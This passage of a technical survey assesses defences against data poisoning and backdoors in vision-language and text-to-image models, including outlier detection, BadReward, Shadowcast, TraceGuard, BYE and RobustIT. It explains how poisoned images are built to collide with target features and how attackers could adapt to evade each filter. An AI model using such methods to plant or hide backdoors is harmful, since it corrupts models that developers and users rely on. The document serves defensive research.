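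False positives also matter more at scale. *Nightshade* (2023) notes that a detector would have to process millions or billions of samples. Suppose a billion pictures include 300 poisons, and the detector wrongly flags one clean picture in 100,000, a rate too low for most tests to measure. It would flag about 10,000 clean pictures. Losing them would hardly affect training, but a flagged picture would almost certainly be clean.

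### Outliers among encoder features

A detector can also ignore the pixels and measure how far a picture's features lie from those of typical pictures. Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this because some features vary much more than others and many vary together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the picture's features and $\mu$ is their average over clean pictures. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies among clean pictures and how each pair varies together.

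If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. A picture that is 1 above average on both features has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while one that is 1 above on one and 1 below on the other has a distance of 4.47, because that combination is rare. The ordinary distance is 1.41 for both pictures.

Many harmless pictures are rare too. An X-ray among holiday photographs would be a clear outlier, but a poison might not be, because its features resemble those of an ordinary check-engine photograph. If the match were perfect, any score computed only from the features would be the same for both, and the developer has no reason to discard check-engine photographs.

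Real collisions are imperfect, so Mahalanobis distance may detect them. Shadowcast minimizes the ordinary distance to the check-engine photograph, but the remaining difference may lie in a direction in which clean features hardly vary. If their standard deviation in that direction is 0.02, an error of 0.1 is five standard deviations. An attacker who expected the check could estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from public pictures and add Mahalanobis distance to the quantity they minimize.

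### BadReward's preference pairs

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested outlier detection on BadReward, their own feature-collision attack on text-to-image models. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision.

Developers often finish training such a model on human preferences. Annotators see a prompt and two pictures and pick the better picture. In one version, a reward model learns from these choices to score pictures, and the image generator then learns to produce pictures that score well. In another, called direct preference optimization (DPO), the generator learns from the choices without a separate reward model.

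The BadReward attacker contributes pairs of pictures but does not control which one the annotators pick. In one of the six tasks, the attacker wants the generator to draw bald people when a prompt mentions a CEO. The attacker first generates three pictures:

- a good picture of a CEO with hair
- a picture of a bald CEO
- a poorer picture of a CEO with hair

The attacker alters the good picture until its features resemble those of the bald CEO, then submits it with the worse picture. Annotators honestly prefer the good picture, but training rewards the features associated with baldness.

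The attack worked with 2% of the pairs poisoned. In the CEO task, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew bald people in 9.38% of pictures before the attack and 92.19% after DPO on the poisoned data. The highest rate in any task was 96.88%. The attack clearly failed in only one case, getting Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw cats in an anime style, perhaps because the model rarely draws them that way. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder under attack and a way into the annotation process, which Duan and colleagues assume rather than demonstrate.

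Asking people to check the labels again would not help. In a blind study, three annotators judged each of 120 poisoned pairs, and their combined verdict favoured the altered picture in 110 (91.67%). Individual annotators favoured it in 78.33% to 89.17% of pairs. When asked to flag anything anomalous, annotators flagged only one altered picture by combined verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the study is small, but it supports the claim that the labels are correct.

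The root-mean-square difference between the altered and original pictures is about four levels per pixel value, calculated from the paper's image-fidelity figures. Raising the limit on pixel changes above 8/255 did not strengthen the attack's effect on the reward model, so the attacker has little reason to make the changes more visible.

### An AUROC of 0.808 and a recall of 6.4%

Duan and colleagues ran six detectors on the poisoned pairs and chose the cut-offs using separate clean pairs. A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned pair as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

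| What the detector scores | Method | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the preferred picture | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the preferred picture | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two pictures' features | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two pictures' features | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
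| Reward for the preferred picture | Cut-off on low rewards | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two pictures' rewards | Cut-off on small gaps | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The detector with the best AUROC, 0.808, misses almost 94% of the poisons at a 1% false positive rate. That AUROC means a poison scores higher than 80.8% of the clean pairs on average, but it has to score higher than 99% of them to be caught at a 1% false positive rate.

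In the published figures, 6.4% of the poisons score high enough to rank among the top 1% of clean pairs, and another 17.4% would rank in the next 4%. Since a poison outscores 80.8% of clean pairs on average, the remaining 76.2% of poisons must outscore about three-quarters of them on average. Most poisons are therefore slightly unusual, but many clean pictures are more unusual.

The AUROC is also the average recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector can have low recall there and still have a high AUROC. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.808 would correspond to a recall of about 14% at 1% false positives. The measured recall was 6.4%, which suggests that the clean pictures have a longer tail of extreme scores.

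In a dataset of 44,000 clean pairs and 900 poisons, about the size and poison rate used here, the 5% setting would remove 2,200 clean pairs and 214 poisons, lowering the poison rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. When the attacker controlled the labels in a task about fruit and strawberries, a rate of 1.5% was enough to produce the largest shift in rewards. So filtering would probably not stop the attack, although Duan and colleagues did not retrain a model on filtered data.

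Even 0.808 may overstate how well the detector finds poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures in this test came from the image generator Flux.1, while the clean ones came from 18 generators. As Duan and colleagues warn, the detector may partly be recognizing Flux.1's style. Scoring the same Flux.1 pictures before the attacker altered them would show how much of the signal comes from the attack.

Isolation Forest performed below chance. It splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each picture from the rest, since unusual pictures usually separate sooner. It rated the poisons as slightly more typical than the clean pictures, which is plausible if the poisons' features imitate those of ordinary pictures.

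The reward detectors also use the prompt, so they are agreement checks. They score each picture with a reward model trained on clean data, which should give a low score if the picture's features suggest something the prompt does not mention. If that reward model uses the encoder under attack, this is similar to the check proposed earlier for Shadowcast, which uses the target's own encoder. Recall was at most 8.6% at a 5% false positive rate, which is better than chance but not very useful. However, a picture of a bald CEO still fits a prompt about a CEO, while a picture with the features of a check-engine light contradicts a low-fuel caption more directly, so the check might work better there.

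Duan and colleagues also tried two safety filters on pictures generated by the poisoned models. In one task, the poisoning made the models add blood to pictures of traffic accidents. The Q16 filter caught 149 of the 159 bloody pictures, but it rejected 75% of all the pictures generated for that task. The Stable Diffusion Safety Checker caught eight of the bloody pictures. In the other five tasks, neither filter lowered the attack's success rate by more than 2.73 percentage points, because the added content, such as baldness or strawberries, was not unsafe. The researchers discuss two other defences, more robust training and erasing the concept afterwards, but do not test them.

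### Changing a picture and measuring how far its features move

A poison's features depend on many small, coordinated changes to its pixels. Mild compression or blur may disrupt some of them, in which case the features should move back towards those of the untouched photograph. A detector can measure this movement as

$$m(x) = \|F(T(x)) - F(x)\|_2$$

where $F$ is the encoder and $T$ is the transformation. As with agreement checks, the encoder has to be one that the attack fools.

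In the two-feature model, suppose compression moves the poison from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) and its clean twin from (0, 1) to (0.05, 0.95). The poison has moved 0.57 and the twin 0.07, so a cut-off between those distances would separate the two. But some clean pictures will also move a long way. For example, a photograph of small print or a distant road sign may lose its meaning when blurred.

An attacker who expects this test can apply the same transformation while making the poison, and the image's features may then stay close to those of the check-engine light even after compression. The developer could respond by choosing at random from several transformations.

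A developer can also use the same transformations as a treatment, by applying them to every picture and training on the results. Xu and colleagues tested this against Shadowcast. When they trained LLaVA-1.5 with random resizing and cropping, the attack remained effective on all four tasks, even when the attacker had not planned for it. The attack became stronger when the attacker used the same cropping while making the poisons. In a separate experiment, they compressed every training picture with JPEG, and the attack remained effective on three of the four tasks. Its success rate rose in most cases when the attacker used an approximation of JPEG while making the poisons.

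If a poison survives compression, a detector may still be able to catch it by measuring how far compression moves its features. In the example above, the half-cleaned poison at (0.5, 0.5) would still raise the wrong answer's score by 0.25 in one training step, compared with 0.45 before compression. That might be enough for the attack, but compression moved the poison's features eight times as far as those of its clean twin. Xu and colleagues did not test such a detector.

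Stronger cleaning has a larger effect, judging by results for *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which alters images to protect privacy rather than to attack a model. *DP²-VL* aims to stop someone from fine-tuning a VLM on a person's photographs so that it will name that person to anyone who asks. Before posting the photographs, the owner alters them, within the same 8/255 limit that Shadowcast uses, to push their features away from where they would normally lie. Cleaning the photographs should then make it easier for the model to name the person again. The table shows how often a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 identified the person in new photographs after training with simple requests for a description.

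| Photographs used for training | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.00% |
| Protected | 2.14% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 75 | 16.50% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24.40% |
| Protected, then DiffPure, 100 steps | 28.15% |
| Protected, then DiffPure, 250 steps | 22.30% |

DiffPure adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. It undid more of the protection than JPEG did at its best setting, but identifications stayed far below 94%. More steps made the result worse, possibly because they also distorted the faces. Miao and colleagues had designed the perturbation to withstand blur, noise and cropping, so a less robust perturbation might be easier to remove.

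They also plotted the features before and after cleaning. Blur and JPEG brought the protected photographs somewhat closer to the clean ones, and DiffPure made the two groups overlap more. A detector would need this kind of movement, but the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and do not give a detection rate. They also don't show how far clean photographs move under the same treatment, which determines the false positive rate.

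### Perturbations that protect the owner

DP²-VL is one of several tools people can use to poison their own pictures. *Nightshade* (2023) presents another as a way to discourage companies from training on pictures whose owners have opted out, and that tool is available as an app for Windows and Mac. According to the LightShed project page, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total.

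Some protections change the text as well. MMGuard (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *To See is Not to Learn*) makes a small change to the picture and inserts a short trigger into the accompanying question or instruction. The model learns to use these changes as an easy shortcut to the answer, so it does worse on ordinary pictures. The paper reports that the protection withstands image transformations and purification.

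Finding such a perturbation in the pixels does not reveal why someone added it. Given the number of downloads, an altered picture in a web crawl is probably more likely to come from its owner than from an attacker. An owner who uses Nightshade may still intend to damage the model, but only if the developer trains on the picture.

The motive for poisoning a picture makes little difference to a developer who discards flagged pictures. That outcome would even count as a success for Nightshade, which would then work as a "do-not-train" filter. The motive matters if the developer instead removes the perturbation and trains on the picture, which LightShed makes possible. Doing so might disarm an attacker's poison, but it would also override the wishes of an owner who added the perturbation to keep the picture out of training.

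The motive also matters when a developer decides whether to investigate a contributor. If fifty altered paintings come from fifty different artists, the artists were probably protecting their work. A single new account that contributes fifty altered photographs of low-fuel lights is much more suspicious, even if a detector gives all the pictures the same score.

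## Comparing examples across the corpus and watching what training does

Fifty altered photographs from a single new account look suspicious because of what they have in common. A developer can look for similarities among examples without knowing who contributed them or finding anything wrong with any one pair. Poisons usually have to resemble one another in some way, because a single example among thousands rarely changes what a model does.

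### Why poisons have to reinforce one another

Li and colleagues built TraceGuard, which they described in a preprint in September 2026, on this requirement. Let $J$ be the attack success rate, and suppose the attack counts as successful if the poisons raise $J$ by at least $\kappa$. To a first approximation each poison adds a small amount to $J$, so the total rise is a sum over the patterns that the poisons share:

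$$\Delta J = R + \lambda \sum_{z} I(z)$$

A pattern $z$ may be a trigger or an association, such as the one between check-engine lights and the words "low fuel". The poisons make up a share $\lambda$ of the corpus. $I(z)$ grows with the number of poisons that carry the pattern and with how consistently they push the model the same way. $R$ covers interactions and the error of the approximation. If there are $m$ patterns and $|R|$ is smaller than $\kappa$, at least one pattern must satisfy

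$$\lambda\, I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{m}$$

For example, if the attacker needs a rise of 50 percentage points, $R$ accounts for at most 10 and the poisons share two patterns, then at least one of the patterns must contribute 20 points or more. Hiding this contribution would weaken the attack, whereas an attacker can hide a typo or a patch of noise without doing so.

The argument has two weaknesses. With many patterns, $m$ is large and no single pattern has to contribute much. The shared pattern also only has to exist in the features of the model under attack, so a different encoder may not show it. Li and colleagues therefore treat detection as a prediction to test rather than a consequence of the derivation.

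### Neighbours among pictures and neighbours among captions

TraceGuard computes features for every picture and every text with a ready-made CLIP model, then finds each example's $k$ nearest neighbours twice, once among the pictures and once among the texts. The developers of the method use $k = 10$. Neighbor Support measures whether examples that are close in one respect are also close in the other:

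$$S_{x\to t}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_x(i)} e_t(i)\cdot e_t(j) \qquad\quad S_{t\to x}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_t(i)} e_x(i)\cdot e_x(j)$$

Here $e_x(i)$ and $e_t(i)$ are the picture and text vectors of example $i$, scaled to length 1, and $N_x(i)$ and $N_t(i)$ are its neighbours among the pictures and among the texts. $S_{x\to t}$ is the average similarity between an example's caption and the captions of the pictures most like its own.

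Neighbor Disagreement takes two steps instead of one. Let $P_x$ be a table in which row $i$ spreads a total weight of 1 over the picture neighbours of example $i$, and let $P_t$ do the same for text neighbours. Multiplying the tables gives the examples that you reach by moving to a picture neighbour and then to one of that example's text neighbours, or the other way round. The measurement is the distance between the two results:

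$$D(i) = \big\|(P_x P_t)_{i} - (P_t P_x)_{i}\big\|_2$$

This illustration uses a corpus of five examples, with invented similarities and $k = 1$. A and B are check-engine photographs with correct captions, and C and D are low-fuel photographs with correct captions. P is a poison whose altered picture has features like those of a check-engine light, but whose caption is about a low-fuel light.

| Pair | Similarity of pictures | Similarity of captions |
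|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C and D | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P and A | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| P and B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P and C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P and D | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Any other pair | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B has the picture nearest to P's, and their captions have a similarity of 0.2, so $S_{x\to t}(P) = 0.2$. C has the caption nearest to P's, and their pictures also have a similarity of 0.2. B has both the picture and the caption nearest to A's, so A's support is 0.9 in both directions.

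The disagreement at P is the distance between the rows of weights for two paths. The first path goes from P to the example with the nearest picture, B, and then to the example whose caption is nearest to B's, A. The second path matches captions first and then pictures, and goes from P to C to D. The two rows are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. From A, both paths go to B and back to A, so the distance is 0.

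| Example | Picture-to-text support | Text-to-picture support | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Poison P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| Clean twin in P's place | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last row replaces the altered picture with the original, which resembles C's picture (0.8) and D's (0.7). The caption is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the changed pixels.

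TraceGuard takes three more measurements. The Image-Text Support Gap is how much more closely an example resembles its neighbours in the medium used to choose them, picture or text, than in the other. For P it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and for A it is 0. Text-Span Frequency, described earlier, is the share of the corpus that contains an example's most common short phrase. Text-Span Erasure Gain is the largest rise in picture-to-text support from deleting any one phrase in the caption. If deleting "low fuel" raised the similarity between P's caption and B's from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain would be 0.3.

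### From six measurements to a removal list

The six measurements have different scales, so TraceGuard ranks the corpus by each one and combines the ranks into five lists. One list combines the two directions of support, another uses Neighbor Disagreement alone, and a third uses the most suspicious of each example's six ranks. The fourth pairs the Erasure Gain with the phrase frequency, and the fifth pairs it with the Support Gap. TraceGuard then counts how many of the five lists place each example in their top 10%.

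TraceGuard next chooses a base list, favouring the one whose top examples also rank high on the others, and decides where to cut it. For each candidate share $p$ of the corpus, from 1% to 70%, it computes the contrast $c$, the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest value of $p\,(c - 2)$. The factor $p$ favours larger sets, and subtracting 2 penalises sets that grow by taking in ordinary examples. With invented counts, the choice might look like this.

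| Share above the cut | Average count above | Average count below | Contrast $c$ | $p\,(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.46 | 4.04 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.23 | 2.67 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 1.75 | −0.050 |

TraceGuard provisionally marks the top 5% of examples. It then looks for phrases that are common among the marked examples but uncommon in the corpus, and forms an alternative set from every example that contains one of them. If it finds no such phrases, it looks for a small group at the top of a list whose raw values are well separated from the rest. It removes the alternative set with the highest contrast, or the provisional set if no alternative qualifies.

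This refinement can matter more than the ranking. On MP-Nav, the provisional set contained 5.0% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean examples, while the final set contained all of the poisons and 4.4% of the clean examples. When Li and colleagues switched off the search for a sharp drop in raw values, MP-Nav succeeded 96.33% of the time after filtering.

### What TraceGuard caught

Using the same settings across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. VDC, the best of the other filters by average recall, removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples. The table compares TraceGuard with a density-based detector on five of the attacks.

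| Attack | Density recall | Density false positives | TraceGuard recall | TraceGuard false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 50.00% | 4.97% | 100.00% | 7.39% |
| MP-Nav | 10.00% | 2.68% | 100.00% | 4.45% |
| CBV | 12.80% | 4.93% | 90.00% | 5.79% |
| Patch Backdoor | 4.80% | 4.95% | 100.00% | 4.53% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.00% | 0.00% | 91.33% | 4.14% |
| Mean of all 19 | 7.41% | 3.76% | 98.44% | 5.38% |

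After training on the filtered data, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. For Shadowcast, it fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. TraceGuard's choice of examples matters, not just the number it removes. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a trigger backdoor that works with only 0.3% of the examples poisoned. This backdoor succeeded 4.2% of the time after TraceGuard filtered the data, compared with 88.8% after the same number of examples were removed at random.

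By contrast, removing half of the Shadowcast poisons with the density-based detector achieved nothing. The success rate rose by half a percentage point.

Filtering also lowered ordinary performance on Shadowcast by 18.8 points. The loss of clean data cannot be the main cause, because the clean-task score still fell from 90.2% to 69.7% when Li and colleagues removed only the detected poisons and kept every clean example. The model evidently learned something from the poisons that helps on the clean test. Their captions correctly describe what a person sees in the images, so they may have supplied names or a style of answer that the remaining data lacks.

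The results vary from run to run. After TraceGuard, TokenSwap succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison and 6.3% in a separate one, and the paper does not explain the difference. All these figures come from the method's designers, who promise to release their code once a venue accepts the paper.

### A disagreement about density

The density-based detector in the table comes from a paper that is much more optimistic about it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that the features of backdoor examples lie in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. A simple way to measure this is

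$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{d_k(i)}{d_k(j)}$$

where $d_k(i)$ is the distance from example $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for one example and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, and the example is probably an outlier. An example in a region of even density scores about 1.

Huang and colleagues report that density-based detectors find CLIP backdoors with high accuracy, even though the attacker may poison only 0.01% of the data. They also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M that a popular open-source CLIP model had already learned.

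In Li and colleagues' tests, however, the detector caught 4.8% of Patch Backdoor's poisons at a false positive rate of 5.0%, which is no better than chance, even though Huang and colleagues had designed it for that family of attacks. The source of the features may explain the poor result. Huang and colleagues studied features from CLIP models trained on the poisoned data, and that training may have pushed the backdoor examples away from the rest. A ready-made encoder would not show this effect. The size of the corpus may also matter, since Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M instead of millions. Until someone finds the cause, the 7.41% average is better evidence about this reproduction than about density as a signal.

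Density-based detection looks for isolated examples, so it will miss Shadowcast's poisons, which have similar captions and therefore cluster together in text space.

### What gave the Shadowcast poisons away

With the cut-off set to flag 5% of clean examples, Neighbor Disagreement alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons, while CLIP similarity caught 2%. Based on the rest of the data, TraceGuard appears to be detecting something other than the feature collision, even though the disagreement in the five-example corpus came from altered pixels.

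P had low Neighbor Support, but the typical Shadowcast poison did not. The median poison had slightly more support than the median clean example, by 0.45 interquartile ranges from picture to text and 0.13 from text to picture. But its Support Gap was 3.86 interquartile ranges above the clean median. An example can have ordinary support and a large gap only if either its picture or its text is unusually similar to those of its neighbours. Here it is probably the text, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all the poison captions about the same subject and they are closer together than clean captions are. TraceGuard may therefore be responding largely to a tight cluster of captions attached to more varied pictures.

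A second clue is that TraceGuard's results did not change with other encoders. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, another pair of image and text encoders, TraceGuard again removed 100% of the Shadowcast poisons and 7.39% of the clean examples. For CBV, it again removed 90.00% of the poisons and 5.79% of the clean examples with two other versions of CLIP. Different encoders are unlikely to divide thousands of examples in exactly the same way, but a rule that removes every caption with certain phrases would give the same result each time. The final sets for these attacks were therefore probably phrase sets.

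If so, TraceGuard used the pictures to identify suspect phrases and then filtered by text. This is consistent with the earlier proof. The removal rule on Shadowcast could work because the captions as a group differed greatly from the clean ones, with a total variation distance of at least 0.93. The same could be true of CBV if the attacker altered only pictures of one subject, such as dogs.

The weaker versions of Shadowcast are evidence for the other explanation, because their poisons stood out less even though there were just as many. It is unclear whether those versions kept the same captions. Running TraceGuard on the clean twins, which have the original pictures and all the same captions, would settle the question, because if it removed them too, it would be detecting the captions.

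The answer matters most for poisons that leave the text unchanged and are spread at random over many subjects. Their captions would not cluster or share a rare phrase, so TraceGuard would have to rely on the altered features alone. The 19 configurations do not appear to include such an attack.

Reading text across the corpus still helps, as the MP-Nav results show. With all six measurements, the attack succeeded 0.67% of the time after filtering. Without the two that use text spans, it succeeded 90.33% of the time, almost as often as with no filter (94.33%). Text-Span Frequency on its own caught none of the MP-Nav poisons, while the Erasure Gain caught 55%. Both use phrases, but the Erasure Gain compares a phrase with the captions of similar pictures. The measurements without text spans were just as necessary. Leaving out Neighbor Support raised the attack's success rate to 95.00%, and leaving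 out the disagreement and the gap raised it to 93.33%.

### What TraceGuard missed, and what it removed for no reason

TraceGuard removed between 5% and 10% of each single-source corpus and 20% of a mixture when the data contained no poisons. As described, the procedure always removes some examples. If no cut gives enough contrast, it provisionally marks the top 1%. A removal is therefore not evidence that anyone attacked the dataset.

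The losses in the mixture were also uneven. TraceGuard removed 41.4% of the examples from CC3M and 5.7% of those from one part of MS COCO, although each had contributed the same number. CC3M's web captions fit their images loosely, which probably makes neighbours disagree even when no example is poisoned. A developer who combines web data with carefully annotated data could lose much of the web data, along with any subjects that only the web data covers.

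TraceGuard had a more serious failure with small amounts of poison. In the main comparison, it caught every BadCLIP++ poison, although they made up only about 0.3% of the corpus. But when Li and colleagues drew new corpora with different poison rates, it caught none at all four rates between zero and 5%, while still removing 10% of the data. At 20% it caught all of them. The paper does not explain why the method succeeded at 0.3% in one corpus and failed at higher rates in others, so the main result may depend on that particular corpus.

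More poison did not always make detection easier either. Against the Concept-Guided Backdoor attack, recall fell from 100% to 3.4% when the poisoned share of the data rose from 10% to 20%.

The choice of encoder can decide the outcome.

| Encoder | Shadowcast recall | Shadowcast false positives | MP-Nav recall | MP-Nav false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.39% | 100% | 4.45% |
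| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.09% | 0% | 5.03% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.28% | 0% | 11.28% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.90% | 100% | 53.30% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.39% | 0% | 9.65% |

Only the default encoder gives a usable result on both attacks. A developer can't know in advance which encoder will work, because that depends on the attack. Running several and removing everything any of them flags would discard about half of the clean data here, because OpenCLIP flags so much of it.

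Several attacks in one corpus can also hide one another. TraceGuard removes one final set of examples, which may not cover every pattern. In a mixture of four attacks, it caught at least 90% of the poisons from three of them but less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. In a mixture of two, it caught all the BadCLIP++ poisons but missed 95% of those from the other attack.

Attackers who know how the filter works can reduce its recall sharply. In some tests, doing so also ruined the attack, as the theory of reinforcement predicts. In others, the attack stayed about as strong as before.

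Li and colleagues tested the theory by estimating how much a training step on each example strengthens the association that the poisons share. For the BadCLIP attack, the ranking by Neighbor Support agreed well with the ranking by this influence (a correlation of 0.76). For the Text-Guided Backdoor attack, no measurement's correlation with influence exceeded 0.26, yet the filter lowered the attack's average success from 34.4% to 1.6%, so it evidently detected those poisons through something other than their individual influence.

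### BYE: where a trained model looks

A developer willing to train on suspect data can observe the effect of the poisons directly. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BYE (Believe Your Eyes), which uses the trained model's attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch contributes as the model starts its answer. When a picture contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor puts most of its attention on the trigger.

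BYE first fine-tunes the model on the whole dataset. It then runs every training example through the model and computes the Shannon entropy of each layer's attention over the image patches. LightShed also computes Shannon entropy, but for its estimate of a perturbation. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 6.36 if attention is spread evenly over them, and 2.21 if four patches share 90% of it equally and the others share the rest equally.

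Only some layers show the difference, so BYE fits two bell curves to each layer's entropies and keeps the layers where the distance between the centres, divided by the combined spread, is at least 2. It averages each example's entropy over those layers, divides the examples into two groups and removes the group with the lower entropy. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the remaining data.

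In the main tests, Rong and colleagues put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the pictures and paired them with a fixed response such as "Backdoor Attack!". Across four datasets and two VLMs, BYE removed between 80% and 99.8% of the poisons, and between 92% and 99.9% of the examples it removed were poisoned. After this filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 12.4% on InternVL2.5. Removing a random fifth of the data instead had barely any effect on the attack.

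Rong and colleagues also moved the square around, gave it a chequered texture and placed several in one picture. All of these triggers are local patches, and the poisoned responses are unrelated to the pictures. The researchers did not test a faint pattern over the whole image or a poison without a trigger.

BYE seems unlikely to find a Shadowcast poison, because the poison's small changes cover the whole picture and leave no single spot where attention would concentrate. The caption is also true, so the attention of a model trained on the poison should focus on the warning light, as it would for the clean twin. Attention might shift in some subtler way, but nobody seems to have measured this.

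### Training that resists the trigger

Xun and colleagues call their method robust instruction tuning (RobustIT). It leaves the poisons in the dataset and changes training in two ways. It adds a penalty,

$$\|H(x) - H(A(x))\|_2^2$$

where $H(x)$ is the connector's output for a picture and $A(x)$ is a copy with shifted colours or a horizontal flip. A second, similar penalty applies to altered wordings of the text. A trigger tends to depend on exact colours, positions and words, while the meaning of an ordinary picture survives such changes. RobustIT also suppresses the connector's most active channels, half of them in the best setting, because triggers tend to produce unusually strong activations.

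Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT against seven backdoor attacks, each pairing a trigger with a response chosen by the attacker, with 1% of the examples poisoned. One trigger was a visible patch in a corner. Others covered the whole picture with a faint overlay, a wave pattern or a hidden signal, so RobustIT, unlike BYE, has been tested against image-wide perturbations. On one captioning benchmark, it cut the attacks' success rates from between 13.9% and 99.0% to at most 3.4%, and caption quality mostly stayed the same or improved. Against the strongest attack on another benchmark, success fell from 81.9% to 8.0% with the channel suppression alone, to 3.3% with the penalties alone and to 0.6% with both.

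Li and colleagues later ran RobustIT on poisons without triggers. It lowered Shadowcast's success by 89.5 points and MP-Nav's by 94.3, about as much as TraceGuard did. This is surprising because Shadowcast still worked after random cropping in Xu and colleagues' tests. The model may simply have learned less. Ordinary performance fell by 36.8 points on MP-Nav and by more than 80 on two backdoors. Xun and colleagues saw no such collapse, even on one of the same attacks, so the settings must differ in some important way. On Shadowcast, ordinary performance fell by 13.7 points, less than the 20.7 points lost by removing all the poisons and nothing else. RobustIT is therefore a serious candidate against Shadowcast, though the evidence comes from one reproduction.

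### What each method costs

The table sets the tests on image-wide and triggerless poisons beside the cost of each method.

| Method | Image-wide changes tested | Triggerless poisons tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Yes | Yes | 29 to 54 minutes for about 100,000 examples |
| BYE | No | No | An extra fine-tuning run and a pass over the data |
| RobustIT | Yes | Not by its designers, but Li and colleagues did | About 14% more training time |

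TraceGuard's running times are totals of stages timed separately on a server with H100 graphics cards. The largest corpus, with 592,000 examples, took between three and four hours. The time grew no faster than the corpus, so 100 million examples might take three to four weeks on the same hardware, though a developer could split the work across servers. Huang and colleagues report that density-based cleaning of CC3M, which has millions of pairs, takes 15 minutes on four A100 cards.

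BYE roughly doubles the compute needed for training. That is practical for someone fine-tuning a pretrained model on 10,000 examples, but hardly for someone training a VLM from scratch. RobustIT needs the least compute for large models because it requires only one run, but it leaves the poisons in the dataset for the next model trained on it.

TraceGuard also discards clean data. At the rates Li and colleagues measured on poison-free corpora, it would remove between 7,900 and 31,600 examples from a clean dataset the size of LLaVA's 158,000-example instruction set.
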